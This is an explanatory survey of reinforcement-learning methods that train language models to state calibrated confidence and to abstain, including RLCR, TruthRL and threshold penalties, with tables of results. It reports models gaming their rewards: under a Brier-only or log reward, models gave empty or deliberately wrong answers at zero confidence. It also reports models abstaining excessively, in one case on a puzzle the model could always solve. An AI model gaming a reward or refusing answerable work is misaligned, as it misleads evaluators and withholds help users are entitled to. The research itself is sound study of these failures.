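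Open-ended questions require a model to name what will happen, such as who will win an election, as well as give a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such questions, written from daily news, with forecasts on a par with those of gpt-oss-120b. The accompanying post, *OpenForecaster*, explains that the researchers adapted the Brier score so that a right answer at 90% earns close to the maximum reward, a right answer at 30% earns a modest one, and a wrong answer at 10% incurs a small penalty. When Ye and colleagues applied this training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. The method trains on articles collected in advance, and the resulting model made about a third fewer searches and other tool calls than the untrained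 one.

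## Rewarding correctness and calibration together, 2025

When a model writes both an answer and a probability that it is correct, rewarding only the probability can make its answers worse. Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further with only a Brier reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0, even though its Brier score and ECE were also 0, the best possible values.

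Their own method, RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"), adds a reward for correct answers. They published it in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The last two columns below give the average reward for answers with a 60% and a 30% chance of being right:

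| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at 60% | Average at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | **0.09** |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

The theorem behind RLCR has two parts: honest confidence earns the most for any given answer, and among honestly rated answers the likeliest one earns the most. Both follow from the identity that proves the Brier score proper. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the expected correctness reward, p, gives

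p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Stating the true chance of being right, p, therefore earns p² on average, and stating any other confidence earns less. Since p² rises with p, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0.

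However, RLCR rewards improvement less on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward would rise by 0.10 in both cases, so RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less than ordinary training does.

A wrong answer never earns more than a right one, but both earn 0 at zero confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, suggests that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the training data. It tries multiplying the Brier term by 1/3, so that every right answer earns at least 2/3.

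He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found another way to read the RLCR reward. Suppose a user sets a cut-off t and sees only the answers with a confidence of at least t. A right answer that gets through scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and a withheld one scores 0. At a cut-off of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. Adding up the score over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives

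∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2,

and the RLCR reward is exactly twice this. RLCR thus trains one model for users with every tolerance for error, all weighted equally.

### The same reward with a log score

The theorem also holds for other bounded proper scoring rules, if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. It fails for the log score, which has no bound. With a bonus of 1 and the log score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer earns on average

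p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. So when a model has less than about a 65% chance of getting a question right, it does better to give a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0, than to make an honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right, and state zero confidence. After training with the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log version, it answered "−1" nearly every time and got none right.

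On HotpotQA, the log version caused no such collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. The researchers suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may matter too, since those for the artificial task mentioned the "−1" option, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover by itself that it could answer wrongly on purpose.

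### An answer followed by its weak points

An RLCR response has four labeled parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate reward enforces this order. Under the instructions for HotpotQA, the model should list specific doubts, such as ambiguities in the question or other approaches that would lead to different answers. It should not suggest corrections, and it may say that it can't find more doubts.

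One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The model trained only on correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", then wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography and gave a confidence of 25%. It still invented an answer, but the low confidence would have given a reader reason to check it.

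The main experiments start from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no chat training. Training uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, with 32 responses per question and one pass over the data.

The researchers trained the model on a harder version of HotpotQA. The questions normally come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts. In the harder version, every question comes with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions keep both key paragraphs, a third keep one, and a third keep neither. The 20,000 training questions therefore include many that the model can answer only from memory or by guessing. A program marks an answer right only if it matches the reference exactly, so the model's confidence has to account for the risk that a correct answer is worded differently from the reference, as well as the risk that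 the answer is wrong.

### Results on HotpotQA

The table gives results on 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both key paragraphs present, and averages over six datasets not used in training. Three of the baselines use the correctness-only model's answers, so they have the same accuracy as that model. Two of them get their confidence from a second 7-billion-parameter model trained as a classifier, one with a log loss and the other with a Brier loss, and the third uses a linear probe.

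| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six others, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| … with classifier, log loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| … with classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| … with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
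| … with answer token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The drop from 0.37 to 0.03 is the paper's best-known result, but the correctness-only model is a weak baseline. It was not trained to state confidence, and it gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%. The classifiers are a fairer comparison. RLCR beats them only slightly on HotpotQA, but it needs one model instead of two.

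RLCR also improved ranking less than one might expect from its ECE. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's answer token probabilities ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, though they did worse on average over the six other datasets.

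RLCR separated right from wrong answers better on 500 held-out questions from the modified version, where missing paragraphs give the model a visible reason for doubt. Its AUROC there was 0.80. Its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.54 for the correctness-only model and 0.12 and 0.13 for the classifiers. Accuracy was 44.4% with RLCR and 46.0% with the correctness-only reward.

The size of the calibration gain varies between models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 under the correctness-only reward to 0.09 under RLCR, but with Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy was within a point of the correctness-only model's in both cases.

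On the six other datasets, the averages hide large differences:

| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
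| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

RLCR was right 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it could be overconfident by at most 9 points on average, and its ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, the error must be mostly overconfidence. Its stated confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle of the scale, which suited the training questions. Damani and colleagues point out that the correctness-only model had a good ECE on CommonsenseQA only because it stated very high confidence everywhere and this dataset was easy. They also acknowledge that RLCR's calibration error on new tasks is often high in absolute terms.

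MIT EECS's April 2026 announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That figure is for HotpotQA, and the average reduction on the six other datasets was 54%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RLCR had a lower ECE than the paper's own method on the training task, but not on new tasks.

Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR transferred better than the classifiers. The written analysis may help. Training confidence while the model's accuracy is changing may make it more robust. And a single model can judge its answer using the internal information that produced it. Their experiments test only the first of these explanations.

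### Whether accuracy suffers

The 0.9-point difference on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points either way. On the six other datasets, RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate on average, but nearly all of this gain came from MATH-500 and GSM8K. The untrained model had scored 46.8% on MATH-500, so RLCR roughly preserved an ability that correctness-only training on HotpotQA had damaged.

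Damani and colleagues reported "no loss in accuracy" in their conference abstract, but changed this to "maintaining strong accuracy" in their May 2026 revision. A ByteDance team (He et al.) later trained models with RLCR and with the correctness-only reward on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA. Over eight benchmarks, the pooled accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter model was 57.4% with RLCR and 58.2% with the correctness-only reward. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it was 64.2% and 64.0%. On HotpotQA, RLCR was about 3 points behind at both sizes. The team trained each model only once, so small differences mean little, but other groups reported clearer losses in accuracy in 2026.

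### Mathematics and a fine-tuning warm-up

For mathematics, the researchers trained on 15,000 problems from a collection called Big-Math, all with numerical answers so that a program could grade them reliably. The first three columns average the results on GSM8K, MATH-500 and held-out Big-Math problems. The last three average five other datasets, including HotpotQA:

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Five others, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
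|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Correctness-only reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| … with classifier, log loss | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| … with classifier, Brier loss | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

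Here plain RLCR only matched the classifiers on ECE and was much worse at ranking answers. Its analyses of mathematical solutions were generic and rarely mentioned a particular step. The researchers therefore added a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each of 500 solutions by the untrained model, without a confidence number.

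In one problem, five friends watch films in overlapping groups, and the solver has to count the different films. The correct answer is 63. The plain RLCR model answered 71, expressed vague doubts about how to interpret the question, and gave a confidence of 60%. The model with the warm-up answered 76. The analysis comes after the answer, so it could not correct it, but it did identify the mistake. The solution had added the films shared by smaller groups when they were already in the total. The model gave a confidence of 30%.

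The warm-up raised AUROC to the classifiers' level, but accuracy on the five other datasets fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. They added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there if the question has nothing to do with mathematics, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned from training on numerical answers, rather than from the forgetting of other skills that the researchers had first suspected. With the new instruction, ECE on these datasets rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, so the warm-up's lead over plain RLCR shrank.

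Models also seem to keep favoring certain confidence values after reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that GRPO can only reinforce confidence values that the model happens to write. The RLCR model in He and colleagues' study wrote only multiples of 0.1, although its instructions allowed any number from 0 to 1. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, an RLCR model tested on Big-Math problems stated mostly high confidence and almost never very low confidence.

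### The reward or the written analysis

RLCR changes both the reward and the response, so either could account for the better calibration. Damani and colleagues separated them by testing each HotpotQA-trained model with and without the analysis:

| Model and response | Tokens per HotpotQA response | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Six others, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
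| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only, with analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only, without analysis | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the analysis. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE by 0.03, while RLCR training lowered it by 0.28 even when the response had no analysis. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the RLCR model had practiced writing analyses during training and left them out only in the test. The second row may be the most useful for a developer who wants short responses, since it shows a large gain in calibration with about 20 extra tokens.

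The analyses contain information about correctness that helps small classifiers judge answers. The researchers trained classifiers of three sizes, one set on the correctness-only model's solutions and the other on RLCR responses with the confidence number removed. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained on RLCR responses performed better. At 7 billion parameters, the two sets performed similarly, so a large classifier can apparently find the same information in the solution itself.

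A further comparison tested whether correctness and calibration need to be trained together. The researchers took the finished correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence, so that training would not favor worse answers. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. The Brier score of 0.24 was no better than the score from stating the same confidence for every answer. The model had learned to state confidence near its average accuracy, but that confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may vary its output too little to be a good starting point, or that the two rewards help each other.

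### Voting with confidence

A common way to make a language model more accurate is to sample several responses and take the most frequent answer. A model trained with RLCR also states its confidence in each response, which allows two variants. One picks the single response with the highest confidence. The other adds up the confidence of the responses that give each answer and picks the largest total. Suppose three responses give answer A at 30%, 20% and 30%, and two give answer B at 70% and 60%. A wins the ordinary vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.3 to 0.8.

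The researchers tried these methods with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on seven datasets. Confidence-weighted voting gave the highest average accuracy. It did better than ordinary voting, than picking the most confident response, and than two similar methods that used the probability of the generated text. Confidence-weighted voting needs no outside reward model to rate the responses, because it uses the confidence scores the model has already written.

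They also kept the answer fixed, sampled several analyses of it and averaged the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only a little, because the analyses mostly led to similar confidences. Confidence varied more when the model solved the question again, as it should if some solutions are better than others.

### Whether rival answers add up

If only one answer to a question can be right, the chances of the different answers can't add up to more than 100%. But a model could state 70% for one answer in one response and 60% for another in the next. To test for this, Damani and colleagues sampled many responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added the averages.

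On HotpotQA, the sums for the RLCR model clustered around 1. On datasets it was not trained on, they often exceeded 1, but by less than the correctness-only model's sums did. A model that always states 100% confidence has a sum equal to the number of different answers it gives. The researchers acknowledge that RLCR may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

### Several answers with a confidence each

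One response can also contain the rival answers. In November 2025, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) combined RLCR with a written probability distribution over possible answers. In March 2026, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. If yᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

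R = Σᵢ yᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

The response earns nothing if it repeats an answer. For questions with only one right answer, it also loses a separate reward for correct formatting if the confidences add up to more than 1.

With three answers, each Brier term has a weight of 1/3 relative to correctness, the same weight that *The Confidence Dichotomy* uses for single answers. An answer that has probability p of being correct, and is given confidence p, adds 2p/3 + p²/3 to the average reward, so raising p increases the reward even when p is small.

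In one medical example, the model assigned 45% confidence to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis. The reference list of plausible diagnoses included pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The response would earn 2 for the two correct diagnoses, minus 0.42 for the average squared error of the confidences, for a total of 1.58.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three datasets: DDXPlus, which asks for plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms; HotpotQA with one or both key paragraphs missing; and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They compared it with ordinary RLCR models, from which they sampled three separate responses. "Average correct" is the paper's measure of how many right answers a set contains, and its values are comparable only within a dataset:

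| Dataset | Answers per response | Average correct | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Three | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | One | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | Three | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

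The sets contained more right answers on all three datasets and used about half as many tokens or fewer, because the model did not repeat its reasoning for each answer. But the top diagnosis on DDXPlus was right much less often, and the researchers acknowledge that training on single answers gives better top answers. The apparent exception is programming, where ordinary RLCR was a weak baseline. The untrained model, prompted for three programs, already got the first one right 37% of the time.

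Calibration improved over a model trained to give three answers but rewarded only for correctness. The researchers measured calibration for whole sets of answers, comparing the stated chance that at least one answer was right with how often at least one was. ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on DDXPlus and from 0.44 to 0.26 on MBPP, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on HotpotQA.

On HotpotQA, this happened because the model strongly tended to write confidences that added up to 1. With so much information missing, one of the three answers was right less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences would usually have added up to far less. The rule against sums above 1 did not discourage a sum of exactly 1. The model could have learned during training that lower confidences would get a higher reward, but it did not.

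## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining, 2025 to 2026

When a model states its confidence, readers can decide whether the answer is reliable enough to use. Developers can also train the model to reply "I don't know" when its chance of being right is below a threshold. To do this, they have to choose the threshold and set the rewards to match.

### What a wrong answer should cost

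Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because most tests, like the correctness-only reward, score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Companies use such scores to choose and tune models, so the incentive to guess affects all of development.

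*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the models were told that only right answers counted and that guessing was fine, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

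The proposed remedy is to put a threshold t into the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive when p, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold t and negative when it is below, so the model should answer only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the preprint). An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

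The American SAT and other exams once penalized wrong answers, and machine learning researchers have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model how confident it should be before answering. A single model can then score best at every confidence threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioral calibration. If the penalty is not stated, which model scores best depends on the penalty, because larger penalties favor models that abstain more often.

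They also have a reason not to rely on calibration error, which is zero for a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model like this using only a Brier reward. Under the threshold rule, such a model would lose points on every question it answered.

### From one threshold to all of them

The threshold rule leads directly to the scoring rules used to train stated confidence. He and colleagues read the RLCR reward as a sum of scores over every cut-off that a user might set. The same kind of sum works for the threshold rule, with a weight w(t) for each threshold. An answer with stated confidence q counts only at thresholds up to q, so the total reward is

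- ∫₀^q w(t) dt if the answer is right,
- −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt if the answer is wrong.

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

∫₀^q w(t) × (p − t)/(1 − t) dt.

The expression inside the integral is positive for t below p and negative for t above p. Raising q therefore increases the reward until q reaches p and decreases it afterwards. If the weighting is positive everywhere, honest confidence is the unique best choice, so the reward is strictly proper.

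With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the two integrals are

- ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer,
- −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q² for a wrong answer.

This is exactly the RLCR reward. The weight 2(1 − t) keeps the penalty bounded as t approaches 1. With equal weights, the reward for a wrong answer would be q + ln(1 − q), which has no lower bound.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by rescaling the scores first. At every threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1. They then average these scores evenly over t. They also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a clipped log score with a bonus for right answers. If the clipping keeps confidence between 0.001 and 0.999, the bonus is ln 999, or about 6.9 on the scale of the log score.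 With a bonus of only 1, Damani and colleagues' log version could favor deliberate errors.

If all the weight is on one threshold, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. As with LACIE's two levels of confidence, the model then has to learn only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold.

### Thresholds written into the prompt

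Wu and colleagues first tried the most direct way to train for every threshold, which was to draw a random t for each training problem, state the rule in the prompt and reward the model by that rule. This failed in preliminary runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold was in the prompt, and it refused too many questions even at t = 0, where abstaining can never help.

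Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had slightly more success with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 on the harder problems in the MATH competition set. Their model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points. The rate varied by 34 points across separate models, each trained with one of the five penalties. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty.

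The average penalty matters because a model that ignores the stated penalty receives, on average, the same reward as one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6. Training can therefore produce a reasonable policy without the model learning to respond to the penalty. Wu and colleagues drew thresholds t uniformly from 0 to 1, and the average penalty, t/(1 − t), is infinite over that range. A model that ignored the threshold would do best by always abstaining, which fits the excessive refusals they saw.

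Models without this training also respond weakly to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, whatever the penalty. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%. Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response in four newer models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), which nearly always abstained more on SimpleQA as the threshold rose. But they still abstained too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question.

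### Applying the threshold afterwards

After the failed runs, Wu and colleagues took the threshold out of the prompt. They trained the model with the averaged reward to state its confidence, and a program compares that confidence with whatever threshold the user chooses. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

Training used only mathematics problems. The tests were BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and the factual questions of SimpleQA. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. The fifth row uses PPO's reward-predicting network. This network is trained to minimize a squared error, so its prediction is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

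| Model and source of confidence | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Stated, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Stated, log-type reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
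| PPO's reward predictor | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, untrained for this | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On BeyondAIME, stated confidence works well for deciding when to abstain. With a confidence cut-off of 50%, the RLCR-trained model made the right choice (answering when right, abstaining when wrong) 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy did not fall, though 100 problems are too few to establish a gain. PPO's reward predictor had the lowest calibration error on mathematics but transferred poorly to factual questions.

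The abstract says the trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA is on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is true of Gemini, whose error is 0.45, but not of Grok-4, whose error is 0.31. The remaining error also led to many wrong answers. With a cut-off of 50%, the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 54% of SimpleQA questions. Since it knew the answer to only 5.8%, it must have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. By the same calculation, the untrained model answered about 80% or more wrongly, so training reduced wrong answers, but the cut-off did not work as intended on the new task.

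Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although they graded only the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences to get the confidence for the whole solution. This let the model be overconfident about every step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Another version used the lowest step confidence instead, which pushes the model to find the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, this version raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

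### A fixed penalty

The simplest design uses a single penalty for wrong answers and does not include stated confidence in the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. It trains with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the same question, so whether abstaining becomes more or less likely depends on the other responses. If one response is right, five are wrong and two abstain, the average reward is −0.5 and abstaining becomes more likely. If five are right, one is wrong and two abstain, the average is 0.5 and abstaining becomes less likely.

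Their comparison model received −1 for abstaining as well as for wrong answers, which amounts to a correctness-only reward. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Each cell shows the correctness-only model first and TruthRL second:

| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 0.8% → 68.5% |
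| Llama3.1-8B | no | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 0% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 2.0% → 47.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | yes | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0.1% → 36.8% |

TruthRL lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and errors by 29 to 58 points. Correct answers made up only 12% to 22% of the net reduction in answers. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is at least 50%, so abstaining was on balance better than giving those answers.

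Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty, which they call λ. It corresponds to a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). For the MATH problems they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B with each penalty. They also trained one RLCR model and withheld its answers whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold:

| Penalty | Threshold | Fixed penalty: right | Wrong | Abstained | RLCR with cut-off: right | Wrong | Abstained |
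|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

A penalty of 1 is a good tradeoff here, since it nearly halves the errors and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Higher penalties bring much smaller reductions in errors.

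A model trained with one penalty does not adapt to another. In a separate test of the same models, the one trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.64 per question when errors carried no penalty, while the one trained without a penalty scored 0.89. When each error lost 10 points, the first scored 0.39 and the second −0.20. However, the training penalty does not have to match the test penalty exactly. At a test penalty of 2, the model trained with a penalty of 1 did slightly better than the one trained with a penalty of 2.

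The fixed-penalty models beat RLCR at every penalty above zero, by 1.5 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 1 and by 18.6 at a penalty of 10. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that learning one decision is easier than learning a whole scale of confidence. Some of the gap also comes from RLCR's coarse confidence values, which can fall just below a strict threshold. RLCR's results in the table hardly change between the 67% and 83% thresholds, so the model can almost never have stated a confidence in that range. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% then withheld a large block of answers that were right about 92% of the time. Showing those answers would have reduced RLCR's deficit at a penalty of 10 from 18.6 points to about 12. RLCR also has a practical advantage, because one model covers all five thresholds.

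### Whether models abstain too much

A model can avoid every error by abstaining on every question, and some of these models did so or came close. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and got 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, but this later fell to about 10%. Even after training, the model with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the model without a penalty solved every time.

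Of 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, 59% referred to effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the model could not finish within about 4,000 tokens, so some abstentions may reflect the length limit more than doubt about the answer.

One reply is that this much caution is correct under a high penalty. On MATH, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 19 points of right answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones, so about 88% of the net loss was right answers. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%. On medical questions, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that none of their medical models was right more than 91% of the time on the questions it chose to answer. In such cases the problem is the choice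 of penalty. This defense does not apply to the puzzle that the model could solve every time.

Wei and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to abstain more selectively than fine-tuning does. As a baseline, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" wherever all 256 were wrong. When given no documents, the fine-tuned Qwen model got 9.8% of test questions right and 11.3% wrong. With TruthRL, their reinforcement learning method, it got nearly twice as many right (18.6%) and a similar share wrong (12.9%).

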